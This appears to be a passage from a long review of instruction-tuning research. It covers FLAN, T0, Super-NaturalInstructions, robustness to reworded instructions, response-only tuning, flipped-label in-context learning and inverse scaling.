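In the first, they held out inference, common sense and closed-book question answering (answering from memory, with no passage to consult) and tuned models on one to seven of the remaining clusters. Average performance on the held-out tasks rose with each added cluster except sentiment analysis, and it was still rising at seven. Using four datasets per cluster instead of one raised it by almost 10% on average. Using ten templates per dataset instead of one made hardly any difference, which surprised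 the researchers, who had written ten to stop the model from depending on particular phrasings.

In a second ablation, Wei and colleagues repeated the procedure on models with 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. The two largest improved substantially on held-out tasks, but the three smallest got worse. So fine-tuning on instructions can leave a model less able to follow new ones. Wei and colleagues suggested, but didn't test, that learning the roughly 40 training tasks had used up the small models' capacity, while the large models had room left to learn how instructions work in general.

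The third experiment removed the instructions from the fine-tuning data. One model was trained on only inputs and outputs, such as an English sentence and its French translation. Another was trained with a tag naming the task and dataset before each input. FLAN averaged 55.2 over four held-out clusters, the model with tags 46.6 and the model with only inputs and outputs 37.3.

This comparison favours FLAN, because the test prompts contained instructions and only FLAN had trained on instructions. But the tag-trained model still scored only 47.0 when Wei and colleagues tested it with tags. Training on many tasks therefore doesn't account for the whole gain, and the natural-language instructions contributed too. This ablation can't show whether the meaning of the instructions mattered, which later experiments tested by removing it.

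### T0: many ways of asking

A month after FLAN, a large international collaboration released T0, a model with 11 billion parameters. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) kept four kinds of task out of a single model's training: inference, pronoun reference, sentence completion and choosing between the senses of a word. They chose inference partly because most people can do it without being explicitly taught.

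T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets with about a sixteenth of the parameters. Sanh and colleagues reported the median score across all their prompts instead of the best score, which makes their test stricter than FLAN's.

What T0 added was variety of wording. An open call brought in 36 contributors, whom the organisers encouraged to be creative. One prompt for detecting duplicate questions has the user pose as an administrator of the website Quora, who wants to know whether two posts can be merged. To measure whether this variety helped, the researchers trained versions with different numbers of prompts per dataset:

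- Going from one prompt to an average of 5.7 raised the median score on 8 of the 11 held-out datasets. It also narrowed the gap between better and worse phrasings on 7.
- Adding prompts that changed the task, such as asking for a question to fit a given answer, raised the median on 9 and narrowed the gap on 8.

Adding more datasets had a less consistent effect. Going from 39 to 49 training datasets raised the median score across phrasings on all five held-out datasets tested, but narrowed the gap between phrasings on only one. Training on more tasks evidently doesn't reliably make a model insensitive to wording.

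T0 also contradicts FLAN on small models, since a version with 3 billion parameters improved on held-out tasks. Sanh and colleagues pointed to two differences, either or both of which could explain this. Their starting model, T5, had learned to fill gaps in text before learning to continue it, and their prompts were more varied. FLAN's result is best read as applying to one kind of model and one set of templates, not as setting a general minimum size for instruction tuning to work.

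### Super-NaturalInstructions: many more tasks

FLAN and T0 each drew on about 60 datasets. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) assembled 1,616 tasks of 76 types in 55 languages, with help from 88 contributors. Its instructions were also longer. The task definitions averaged 57 words and usually came with a few correct and incorrect examples.

Super-NaturalInstructions held out 12 categories containing 154 tasks, 119 of them in English. It also excluded any training task that came from the same source dataset as a test task, which left 757 training tasks for the English experiments. The resulting model, Tk-Instruct, had to answer in free text. Its answers were scored with ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording an answer shares with a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

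| Model | Parameters | Score on held-out English tasks |
|---|---|---|
| T5, adapted to continue text | 11 billion | 30.2 |
| T0 | 11 billion | 32.3 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 45.0 |
| InstructGPT | 175 billion | 52.1 |
| Tk-Instruct | 11 billion | 62.0 |
| T5 fine-tuned on the test tasks themselves | 11 billion | 74.3 |

Tk-Instruct beat a version of InstructGPT 16 times its size, but it had an advantage because it had trained on hundreds of instructions in exactly the layout used in the test. Familiarity with the layout can matter a lot. T0 rivalled GPT-3 on its own held-out tasks, but on this benchmark it was barely better than the model it had started from. Wang and colleagues suspected that the instructions were too different in style from T0's training prompts.

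They found a similar effect inside their own collection, using models with 3 billion parameters. A model tuned on definitions alone scored 45.0 when given only a definition. A model tuned on pairs of examples scored 22.4 with the same definitions, although it reached 49.3 when given examples, so learning to infer a task from examples evidently doesn't teach a model to follow a definition. Tuning on both largely solved this problem, with scores of 42.1 for definitions and 49.0 for examples.

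Scores on held-out tasks kept rising with the number of training tasks, though each further gain required multiplying that number. Adding more examples of the same task stopped helping at around 64 per task. In *Multi-Task Transfer Matters During Instruction-Tuning*, Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024) tuned a smaller T5 model on 619 of these tasks and got strong results on new tasks with only ten examples per training task. With more examples, the results on new tasks declined.

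They attributed the decline to forgetting. When fine-tuned further on unseen tasks, the instruction-tuned model adapted less well than the untuned model did. Forgetting might also have contributed to the problems with FLAN's small models. Mixing ordinary pretraining text back into the instruction data reduced the forgetting and improved performance on new tasks.

A mixture like that blurs the line between base training and instruction tuning. The line was already somewhat blurred, because base training includes practice at answering questions. Sanh and colleagues noted that many websites consist of trivia questions followed by their answers, and they suspected that such pages explain much of what base models can do without examples. If so, a task held out of the fine-tuning data may still be well represented in the base training data.

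### The same request in unfamiliar words

A model that has learned to follow instructions should still follow them when they are reworded. Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, asked 36 graduate students in language processing to write new instructions for existing benchmark tasks. They compared how five models from the Flan-T5, T0 and Alpaca families, with between 3 and 13 billion parameters, performed with these instructions and with instructions from the models' training collections.

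Every model did worse on average with the new wording. The drops ranged from 2.2 percentage points for the larger Flan-T5 to 5.6 for the smaller Alpaca, with a mean of 3.8. The paper's text gives a mean of over five, which doesn't match its table. Tests of Flan-T5 at sizes from 80 million to 11 billion parameters showed no sign that the gap closes as the model gets larger. A later version of the paper reported that the drop was statistically significant for every model except T0++, a variant of T0 with more training data.

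A few datasets account for much of the average loss of 3.8 points. On general knowledge questions with four options, where the students' instructions resembled the familiar ones, most models lost less than a point. On one dataset about explanations for pronoun choices, T0++ fell from 99.6% to 60.9%. On a fact-checking dataset, the smaller Alpaca fell from 51.4% to 18.1%. So new wording usually made little difference but occasionally led to a large drop, which is harder for a user to notice than a steady small loss.

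Sun and colleagues also tried a remedy. They placed a short sequence of trainable numbers in front of the prompt, left the rest of the model alone, and adjusted the sequence to reduce this quantity:

loss = (1 − λ) × error on the correct answer + λ × difference between the outputs for the original and paraphrased instructions

The second term uses KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and λ was 0.8. GPT-4 wrote the paraphrases. The method therefore rewards the model for giving the same answer however the request is worded.

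On the more varied of the two benchmarks, accuracy with new wording rose from 51.9% to 53.7% for Flan-T5 and from 42.9% to 46.6% for Alpaca. These gains recovered a bit under half of Flan-T5's original loss and almost four fifths of Alpaca's. On the general knowledge questions, Flan-T5 gained 0.4 points and Alpaca gained 2.1. Fine-tuning the whole model on the paraphrases made both models worse, so exposure to more wordings wasn't enough at this stage.

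These models are far behind current ones, and the exact figures are out of date. But a more recent test shows a sharper version of the same weakness in models of that generation. In *Superfluous Instruction*, Suzuki, Sakai and colleagues (2025) added a harmless phrase to FLAN's templates, telling the model to answer "without generating unrelated text". They then replaced "text" with nouns common in the training templates.

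For FLAN-UL2, a model with 20 billion parameters, accuracy on the general knowledge questions fell from 53.1% with the standard instruction to an average of 33.3%. It fell by only 1.2 points with "answers" but by 35.1 points, to 18%, with "questions". Picking options at random would give 25%, so the model was probably often not picking an option at all. "Generating" and "questions" together may have pointed to a different task, since instruction collections include reversed tasks that ask for a question to match an answer.

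### When a right answer doesn't need the instruction

Suzuki et al. could see this kind of failure because they counted an answer only if it exactly matched the expected one. Sanh et al. and Sun et al. instead took the most probable of the allowed answers as the model's choice. Wang et al. noted that FLAN's classification tests worked this way too.

Suppose a model reads the exercise-bike transcript and assigns 90% probability to continuing the conversation, 3% to "No" and 1% to "Yes". The test marks it correct, although a user would nearly always have received more conversation. Ranking the options measures whether the model can do the task once all other responses are ruled out, not whether it would have attempted the task without the list.

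Free writing fixes that problem but not a second one, which is that the input often reveals the task by itself. A passage followed by a claim and the options "yes", "no" and "impossible to say" leaves little doubt about what to do. Sun and colleagues tested this with the larger Flan-T5 on seven datasets, changing only the instruction:

| Instruction | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| From the most similar training task | 60.5% |
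| From a different training task with the same answer format | 57.4% |
| New and correct, written by the students | 56.8% |
| New and correct, written by the dataset's designer | 56.4% |
| Irrelevant nonsense | 39.3% |
| From the most similar training task, but negated | 30.0% |

They stressed that a wrong but familiar instruction beat a correct but new one. The gap is only 0.6 points, well within the variation between instructions, so it is safer to say that the wrong instruction did about as well, which is still striking. In one case, the model had to identify the language of a sentence, but the instruction asked for the category that a set of four words belongs to. Flan-T5 scored 29.3% with this instruction and 28.8% with the students' correct ones.

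A model that identifies the language there has done the wrong task by the definition of task misidentification, but it still gets full marks on the benchmark. Ordinary held-out tests can't detect this, because the input almost always suggests the same task as the instruction. AmbiBench avoided the problem by making every input fit two tasks equally well.

Another way to test whether a model uses its instruction is to negate the instruction, so that the usual answer becomes wrong. Flan-T5 was less accurate with negated instructions than with nonsense ones, so it was not simply ignoring the words. But lower accuracy alone doesn't show whether it followed the negated instruction or just did the original task badly.

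## What models learn from instruction examples: experiments that take parts away

Sun and colleagues changed the instructions given to models that were already trained. Other researchers have instead removed one part of the training examples and tested what the resulting model can still do.

A model could learn either of two things from these examples. One is how to work out the task from the wording. The other is what a response looks like: which labels it may contain, how long it should be, and that it should answer the request instead of adding more requests. The two explanations predict different results when part of the example is missing:

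| Change to the training examples | If models learn to read the task | If models learn what responses look like |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions list the allowed labels but don't explain the task | Much worse on new tasks | Hardly any worse |
| Responses only, no instructions | Unable to follow instructions | Almost as good |
| Only one kind of task, such as writing poems | Poems on request, but little else | Poems in response to everything |

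If a model does well after training on examples with the instructions removed, it may be ignoring instructions and guessing in the right format, or it may have already learned to read instructions in base training.

### Task definitions without their meaning

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, used the Super-NaturalInstructions tasks and a T5 model with 770 million parameters. In one task, the model reads a short story with two possible middle sentences and picks the one that makes the story incoherent. The full definition explains this, but the simplified definition contains only "Label: 1. Label: 2." For tasks with open-ended answers, Kung and Peng deleted the whole definition.

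Models trained and tested with simplified definitions scored almost as well as models trained and tested with full ones. Kung and Peng found much the same with LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta with 7 billion parameters:

| LLaMA-7B | Classification (exact match, %) | Open-ended tasks (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|
| No tuning, full definitions | 4.4 | 14.3 |
| Tuned with simplified definitions | 56.6 | 45.8 |
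| Tuned with full definitions | 59.2 | 48.8 |

The meaning of the definitions accounted for about 3 points of the total gains, which were 55 and 34. Removing the instructions from FLAN's training had lowered scores much more, but Kung and Peng think that definitions help in such experiments only by telling the model which outputs are allowed.

However, every prompt in these tests also contained one or two solved examples. An example can show the task by itself, so the model may not have needed the definition. *Did You Read the Instructions?* (Yin, Vig and colleagues, 2023) sorted the content of the definitions in the same collection into eight types. According to Kung and Peng's summary, models did as well or better when the definition kept only the user's intent. Models may therefore be able to do without most of the text in a definition but still need the statement of the task.

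Kung and Peng also trained models on misleading examples, whose outputs had the right format but were wrong. With up to 50 training items per task, these models did almost as well as models trained on correct examples, and with 200 they did slightly worse. But wrong examples at test time hurt every model, even those trained on wrong examples or no examples, mostly on analogies such as "soda : can, water : ?", where the answer is "bottle". The models trained on wrong examples or none must therefore have learned to use the content of examples elsewhere, presumably in base training.

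Guessing explains much of the improvement on classification. Picking an allowed label at random scores 42.6%. The untuned T5 model scored 12.8%, and tuning it on one item per task raised this to 43%. The same tuning raised the share of answers that were allowed labels from 27% to 97%. If the model guessed at random whenever it gave an allowed label, it would score about 11.5% before tuning (27% of 42.6%) and 41% after, close to its actual scores. So at this stage the model had learned to give the right kind of answer and very little else. With 200 items per task it reached 52%, which guessing can't explain.

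The same problem distorts comparisons between models. T0 had done badly on Super-NaturalInstructions, and its classification score of 34% was below chance. But only 65% of its answers were allowed labels. When Kung and Peng forced it to choose an allowed label, it scored 51%, ahead of their version of Tk-Instruct. T0 could often do the task but didn't give a valid answer.

Some instruction-tuned models depended more on the definitions. Alpaca is LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on 52,000 varied instructions, which resemble users' requests more than academic tasks do. When Kung and Peng simplified the definitions, Alpaca, without further tuning, lost 3.4 points on classification tasks and 9.6 points on open-ended ones. It evidently relied more on the definitions when the format of the answer provided fewer clues.

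One reason a model may learn so little from definitions is that many training pairs barely need them. A factual answer can fit both "answer the question" and "summarise the passage". Kadasi, Upperwal and Singh (2026), in *Task-Specificity Score*, measure how much an instruction matters by having a language model write four other instructions for the same input:

score = log [P(output | instruction, input) ÷ average P(output | alternative instruction, input)]

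If the output has a probability of 0.2 under its own instruction and averages 0.2 under the alternatives, the score is zero, and the pair doesn't train a model to use the instruction. If the alternatives average 0.01, the score is log 20, or about 3. Small models trained on high-scoring examples did better on four general benchmarks, especially when they trained on only a small part of the data. Those benchmarks don't measure task identification, but the result fits AmbiBench, where only training on ambiguous prompts helped.

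### Training on responses alone

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two base models, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B, on the 1,030 responses in the LIMA dataset. They left the space for the instruction blank, so nothing in the training connected a response to a request. In a blog post about the work, Hewitt recalled expecting a "nonsense model" and running the experiment only to make sure that it failed.

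To score the result, a language model acting as judge compared pairs of responses to the same request, with a correction for length. The opponent was always the same base model fine-tuned on LIMA in the normal way, with instructions. These are the win rates, including those for the narrower training described below:

| What the researchers added to the base model | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
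| Nothing | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Responses without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| School maths problems with solutions | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Three hand-written rules, no training | 24.4% | – |

A win rate of 50% would mean equal quality. The opponent already follows instructions, so a model can follow them too and still lose most of the time. If both write a recipe for tiramisu, for example, the model with the worse recipe loses even though it did the right task. It is more useful to compare a model's win rate with the base model's 2.4% than with 50%.

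The win rate doesn't measure how many requests a model attempted, though. A model that matched its opponent on half the requests and responded to the rest with more questions would score about 25%, as would a model that attempted every request and did somewhat worse on all of them.

Hewitt and colleagues suggested that the base model already connects requests with suitable responses but gives all responses too little probability to produce them. As an invented example, suppose that after a request for a tiramisu recipe, the base model gives relative weights of 100 to writing another request, 1 to the recipe and 0.01 to an answer to an unrelated request. Training on responses alone might multiply the weight of anything that looks like a response by 1,000. The weights would then be 100, 1,000 and 10, making the recipe the most likely output even though the training never linked it to the request.

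They tested one part of this directly by comparing the probability of an instruction's real response with that of a response to a random other instruction. The base Llama-2-7B gave the real response a higher probability 80.4% of the time, and the instruction-tuned version did so 77.4% of the time. For OLMo the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. So tuning didn't improve this ability. The test is easy, though, because a random response is usually about a different subject. A model could pass without distinguishing a request for a tiramisu recipe from a request for the history of tiramisu, and distinctions of that kind matter most in task misidentification.

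An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, repeated the experiment with newer models and larger datasets. People judged about 90% of the responses from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 trained only on responses acceptable. The researchers also added refusals to the training data, without the dangerous requests being refused. The models then refused dangerous requests nearly as often as models trained on the pairs did, and the two groups refused harmless requests at similar rates. A model that ignored the prompt couldn't have done this, so guessing doesn't explain these results.

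Pairing instructions with responses did help with details. On 500 requests that combined several requirements, Llama-3.1-8B met 77% of the requirements after normal instruction tuning and 69% after training on responses alone. One request asked for physics questions, each followed by keywords in brackets, separated by semicolons. The model trained on responses alone did the right general task, but it put the keywords before the questions and separated them with commas.

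### Poems, programs and three rules

Training a model only on poems mostly doesn't make it write poems whatever the user wants, though it should if models learn what a good response looks like. Hewitt and colleagues trained on 571 poems, each paired with a request that gave its title, and on four other narrow datasets, including recipes and maths problems. Asked how US states got their names, the recipe-trained model listed states and the origins of their names. The only obvious trace of the recipes was the hyphen at the start of each line. The maths-trained model usually answered ordinary requests normally, but ended with four hash signs and a number, as every solution in its training data did. On requests that closely resembled its training problems, it adopted the full style of those solutions.

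The chess-trained model was the exception. When asked about the names of the states, it wrote out a chess game, a clear case of task misidentification. Hewitt and colleagues thought this might be because chess games begin with one of very few moves. Another possible reason is that the dataset's inputs were only the two players' ratings, which don't resemble a request.

Both explanations in the table of predictions get this wrong. Poem training shouldn't teach a model to read requests about geography, and it certainly doesn't teach what a good answer to one looks like. Hewitt and colleagues proposed that the change from continuing text to following instructions is simple enough for many kinds of training to cause it by accident. To show that a simple change can be enough, they wrote one by hand. They multiplied the base model's probability for each possible next token by a factor from three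 rules and rescaled the results to add up to 1:

P(token) ∝ P(token under the base model) × e^(sum of the rules' scores)

- The score for ending the response rises steadily, by 15 over the first 250 tokens. After 100 tokens it is 6, which multiplies the chance of stopping by about 400 before rescaling.
- Fifteen tokens get a fixed score everywhere. The left angle bracket, which base models produce when they copy the prompt's formatting, gets −4, a factor of about 0.02.
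- Every token already used in the response gets −1.5, a factor of about 0.22.

Together, the rules raised Llama-2-7B's win rate from 2.4% to 24.4%, and removing any one of them lowered it to between 10% and 16%. None of the rules depends on what the instruction means, so any understanding of the request in these responses must have come from the base model.

The sample outputs are less impressive than the win rate. When a user asked for actors who started their careers on Broadway, the model introduced a list of actors but then listed shows and films. When asked how the states got their names, it gave a general description of the United States. Only its answer to a question about the rules of kickball was really good. The experiment's rules stopped the model from continuing the prompt, but it still tended to do a related task instead of the one asked. In his blog post, Hewitt said that narrow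 fine-tuning probably doesn't teach models these particular rules. The experiment shows that a simple change can make a model respond to instructions, but it doesn't explain why training on poems produces such a change.

### Ninety tuning runs and their base models

If instruction tuning mainly gives access to what a base model can already do, a tuned model should succeed and fail on the same tasks as its base model does with good examples in the prompt. Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, tested this with 90 tuning runs on three base models: Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and Mistral 7B. Each of the main runs used 20,000 examples from 37 of FLAN's datasets. Some results for the larger Llama-2 model, averaged over three runs, are:

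| Task | Guessing | Base model, no examples | Base model, with examples | Tuned model, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, inference (included in the tuning data) | 33 | 33.9 | 37.0 | 80.7 |
| StoryCloze, choosing a story's ending | 50 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 81.6 |
| SocialIQA, social situations | 33 | 36.9 | 63.7 | 61.1 |
| GSM8K, school maths | – | 0.7 | 58.2 | 51.0 |
| Logical deduction | 20 | 18.9 | 28.7 | 26.6 |
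| Tracking seven shuffled objects | 14 | 14.6 | 14.0 | 13.2 |

Across tasks, the tuned model's scores correlated significantly with the base model's scores when the base model had examples in its prompt. The scores matched most closely on tasks unlike anything in the tuning data. Tuning didn't help on tasks where examples didn't help the base model. Bigoulaeva and colleagues concluded that tuning adds no fundamentally new abilities, and that what a model learned in base training limits which tasks it can solve.

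The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because some tasks are easier than others for almost any language model, so the scores of two unrelated models would probably correlate too. A better test would check whether a tuned model resembles its own base model more than it resembles others. The tuning was also light by current standards and involved no reinforcement learning.

One of their additional experiments suggests the opposite. They tuned the model on everything except inference and tested it on MNLI, an inference dataset. It scored 51.2%, while the base model with inference examples in its prompt scored 41.5%. FLAN's inference results showed a similar pattern, with the same two possible explanations.

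Another experiment separates identifying a task from doing it. Bigoulaeva and colleagues trained a model to write two examples of the requested task before answering. They then gave the base model only those examples and the question. On school maths, this raised the base model's score from 0.7 to 52.0, close to the 58.2 it reached with real examples. The tuned model had identified the task well enough to write useful examples of it, and the base model did the arithmetic. The method worked much less well on DART, where the task is to write sentences from structured data. There the base model scored 13.2 with the generated examples and 62.4 with real ones.

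### Why a few tasks teach many, and what comes with them

The LessWrong post *instruction tuning and autoregressive distribution shift* offers a reason why instruction tuning carries over to new tasks. During tuning, the model sees many task descriptions, each paired with a text that does the task well. The simplest rule that fits these examples is that a task description is followed by a good attempt at the task, and a model that already understands descriptions can apply this rule to tasks it never saw in tuning. In effect, tuning conditions the model to treat the text it is about to write as high quality, much as a prompt might by calling the model a highly capable expert.

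This fits the results of training on responses alone reasonably well. A model can't learn the rule from those responses, because the descriptions are missing, but it can learn that good responses come next. This also fits the poem results, if "do what the text asks" is easier to learn than "write a poem whatever the text asks".

The post is mainly about a side effect, overconfidence. In base training, every new token comes from outside the model and may contain real information. If a physics professor's article calls a method the state of the art, the claim is probably true, and the rest of the article will probably agree with it. A model therefore learns to rely on earlier text when predicting later text. But when it writes its own response, the earlier text may include things it made up. Instruction tuning makes this worse by making the response resemble expert writing, because experts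 seldom stop halfway to say they were wrong.

Training a model to answer "I don't know" is also harder than training it to give right answers, because the person writing the example has to know which facts the model has learned as well as what is true. A commenter replied that o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, had made progress on this, citing a published example in which it noticed that it hadn't yet worked out a fact and went back to do so. The post reports no experiment and discusses only facts, but its argument might extend to tasks, because once a response has begun to solve the wrong problem, its opening becomes evidence that this was the problem to solve.

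### How much was already there

"Instruction tuning reveals an ability that was already present" is hard to test until someone defines "present". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define it by how much information one has to add to a model to reach a given score:

C(task at score δ | model) = length of the shortest program that uses the model and scores at least δ

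The program might contain a prompt, some compressed training examples or a small set of adjustments to the model. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program that works, so the researchers could only find short ones. One program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the base version of Olmo3 32B from below 30% to 72.2% on school maths. No program they tried got a 7-billion-parameter Olmo3 with random weights above 1.1%, so nearly all of the ability came from base training.

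The best score found for the base version of that smaller model required a program of about 5 million bits. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits improved the score little further. But post-training also raised the best score itself, from 58.4% to 82.8% for another model, SmolLM3. That gain is too large to come only from easier access to what the base model could already do, though SmolLM3's training data included examples for this test, which could explain part of it.

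Other evidence also suggests that tuning makes existing abilities easier to access rather than adding new ones, at least for some skills. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) compared how well base and tuned versions of OLMo 2 follow objects through a story. Tuning improved answers to explicit questions by up to 52.4 points, but scores on an implicit measure of the same skill didn't improve and sometimes fell. Tuning can even hide an ability. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) found that base models beat their tuned versions by as much as 32.67 points on school maths when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning without examples.

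The term "base model" is also becoming less clear. Hewitt and colleagues couldn't rule out that instruction data had been deliberately included in Llama-2's base training, so they also tested OLMo, whose developers had not deliberately added any. The two models gave similar results. But *FineInstructions* (2026) describes base training in which instructions and answers entirely replace ordinary documents. An ability found in such a base model could have come from instruction data.

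These experiments give good evidence that base models can already recognise many ordinary requests, and that a little training of almost any kind leads them to respond. The evidence is much weaker for requests where one detail changes the task. The tests of training on responses alone mostly used requests whose subject made the task obvious, and training on real instruction-response pairs helped most clearly with meeting detailed requirements.

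Pandere and Ranka (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, compared the internals of base and tuned models when a prompt contradicts something they learned in training. In three model families, tuning mostly changed the strength of components that already resolved such conflicts in the base model, rather than replacing them. This supports the idea that tuning reuses what the base model already has. But the tuned models were far more likely than the base models to reject a brief statement in the prompt when it contradicted their memory. If tuning simply made models better at reading what the user wrote, it should have had the opposite effect.

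## Flipped labels, redefined words and unusual number bases

A tuned model is sometimes right to reject a brief statement in the prompt that contradicts what it learned in training, because users make mistakes. This justification is weaker when the user has openly announced a change. Researchers have tested this case by swapping the labels in a prompt's examples, redefining familiar symbols and moving arithmetic into other number bases. These changes are easier to see than the word "Monday" in the cowboy example, so a model that sticks to the old convention has probably not just overlooked a word.

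### Examples with the labels swapped

Random labels in a prompt's examples reduced most models' performance only a little, but they don't define a rule that a model could follow instead of the usual one. Swapped labels do define such a rule, because if every favorable film review in the prompt has the label "negative" and every unfavorable one has the label "positive", the examples consistently show a new task.

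Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, tested five families of models from OpenAI and Google on prompts with flipped labels. Each prompt held 16 examples per label, and the tests covered sentiment, hate speech and several other kinds of classification. They left the answer key unchanged, so a low score could mean that a model had followed the flipped labels. A model that normally gets 90% would still get 90% if it ignored the flip and 10% if it adopted the flip completely.

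Scored against the normal labels, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5% when the labels were swapped, so it mostly followed the new rule. Small models hardly changed their answers, and even the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 fell only to about the level of guessing. Jerry Wei and colleagues concluded that only large models can override the usual meaning of a label, which would be unexpected if size mainly strengthened learned associations.

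They also compared PaLM, a base model from Google, with Flan-PaLM, the same model after instruction tuning. With all the labels swapped, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, while no Flan-PaLM model scored below random guessing. But when the researchers replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which have no usual meaning to override, Flan-PaLM outperformed PaLM by 9.6 percentage points at the smallest size. Instruction tuning therefore improved learning from examples, but it strengthened reliance on the usual meaning of labels even more.

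This makes sense because in collections like FLAN, "positive" always means positive, and a model can usually get the answer from the instruction and the label names without using any examples. But instruction tuning doesn't always have this effect. OpenAI had also trained text-davinci-002 to follow instructions, and it adopted the swapped labels more fully than PaLM did. Jerry Wei and colleagues didn't use OpenAI's models to measure the effect of tuning, because they couldn't tell how else the models differed.

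### Symbol tuning

If a model never needs the examples during tuning, one remedy is to tune it on tasks it cannot do without them. Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*. They took 22 classification datasets, removed the instructions and replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, words or strings of letters from a pool of about 30,000. A film review might then have the label "Foo", and the model could work out what "Foo" meant only from the other reviews in the prompt. The AmbiBench researchers had used a similar principle when they fine-tuned GPT-3 on ambiguous prompts.

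The researchers gave this extra training to Flan-PaLM and tested it on swapped labels, which had not appeared in the training. This time they swapped the answer key as well, so a higher score means the model followed the examples more often. Scores rose by 26.5 points for the model with 8 billion parameters, 33.7 for 62 billion and 34.0 for 540 billion.

These gains are large, but the models started far below guessing and, on average, did not end up significantly better than guessing. They clearly adopted the new rule on some datasets. On the rest, symbol tuning seems to have weakened the old convention without reliably replacing it with the new one.

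The method worked better when the model did not have to override an existing convention. When prompts included instructions but used arbitrary labels, the 62-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 57.0% to 71.4%. However, the method lowered the smallest model's accuracy on ordinary prompts, with instructions and normal labels, from 63.9% to 57.6%.

Later papers disagree on whether small models can follow swapped labels. The subtitle of *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) states that they cannot, while *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that every model tested learned swapped labels from examples, including two with only 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters. The two papers used different tasks, and the number of examples may also matter, since a model that fails with a few may succeed with many. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of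 In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model learned to swap sentiment labels but needed substantially more examples than it did to take on a persona.

### Tasks that larger models did worse

Jerry Wei and colleagues found that larger models are better at dropping a convention, but a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, found cases of the opposite. It offered up to $100,000 for a task on which language models get worse as they get bigger. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that the organisers received 99 submissions and gave 11 of them third prizes of $5,000. They awarded no higher prizes, partly because many of the tasks didn't show clearly enough that the failure would matter in the real world.

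In four of the winning tasks, the wrong option is what a familiar habit would produce:

| Task | What the model has to give | Correct option | Wrong option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | The end of a quote that starts "Absence makes the heart grow" and must end in "heavy" | heavy | fonder |
| Redefine | The first digit of π, with π redefined as 462 | 4 | 3 |
| Resisting Correction | An exact copy of a sentence containing the typo "prios" | prios | priors |
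| Sig Figs | 93786.33378597 to two significant digits | 94000 | 93786.33 |

On Memo Trap, nearly every family of models got steadily worse with size, and GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model. The trend on Redefine was noisier, but the largest model in every family did worse than the smallest. Paid workers agreed with the intended answer on every Memo Trap and Redefine item they checked.

Sig Figs is the clearest case of task misidentification. The wrong option is the number correctly rounded to two decimal places, so a model that chooses it has done a different task correctly. The smallest models scored at chance because they could do neither kind of rounding. Most of the larger families then fell well below chance, which requires some ability to round to decimal places.

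That account fits Memo Trap and Redefine less well, because even the smallest models tended to score above guessing on them, possibly because the correct option already appears in the prompt ("heavy" as a word, "4" at the start of 462). A weak model that tends to repeat recent text would then do well without understanding the task, and the downward trend would partly reflect larger models repeating recent text less.

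Another weakness of Memo Trap is that it compares only the probabilities of "heavy" and "fonder" as the next word. A model could write "fonder" first and still end the sentence with "heavy", as in "fonder and the suitcase heavy". McKenzie and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested adding a full stop to both options.

Training to follow instructions didn't reliably help. On Resisting Correction, performance declined more steeply with size in Anthropic's models trained with human feedback and in OpenAI's fine-tuned versions of GPT-3. McKenzie and colleagues found this surprising, but it agrees with the results for Flan-PaLM. A tuned model has probably learned from many examples that good responses are well spelled, and copying a typo goes against that.

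### The trends that turned around

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues at Google (2022) soon tested whether the decline would continue by running the same 11 tasks on PaLM models with up to 540 billion parameters. The largest took about five times as much computing to train as any model in the contest. Accuracy still fell with size on only four tasks. It rose steadily on one, and on the other six it fell at first and then rose again.

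The researchers suggested that each task contains an easier "distractor" task. In their explanation, small models can do neither task, medium-sized models can do only the distractor, and large models can ignore the distractor and do the real task. This is plausible for Sig Figs, where PaLM's accuracy recovered strongly. The researchers didn't test the explanation, and they noted that on several tasks the largest model was still no better than the smallest.

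Wei, Kim and colleagues counted Memo Trap, which uses altered quotations, among the tasks where performance fell and then rose as models grew, but the rise was slight and the largest PaLM model still scored below the smallest. Redefine, which changes the meaning of symbols, was one of four tasks where performance kept falling. Adding one solved example to the prompt flattened the trend on Redefine. Having the largest model reason step by step added only about 6 points more, although this method helped a good deal on most other tasks.

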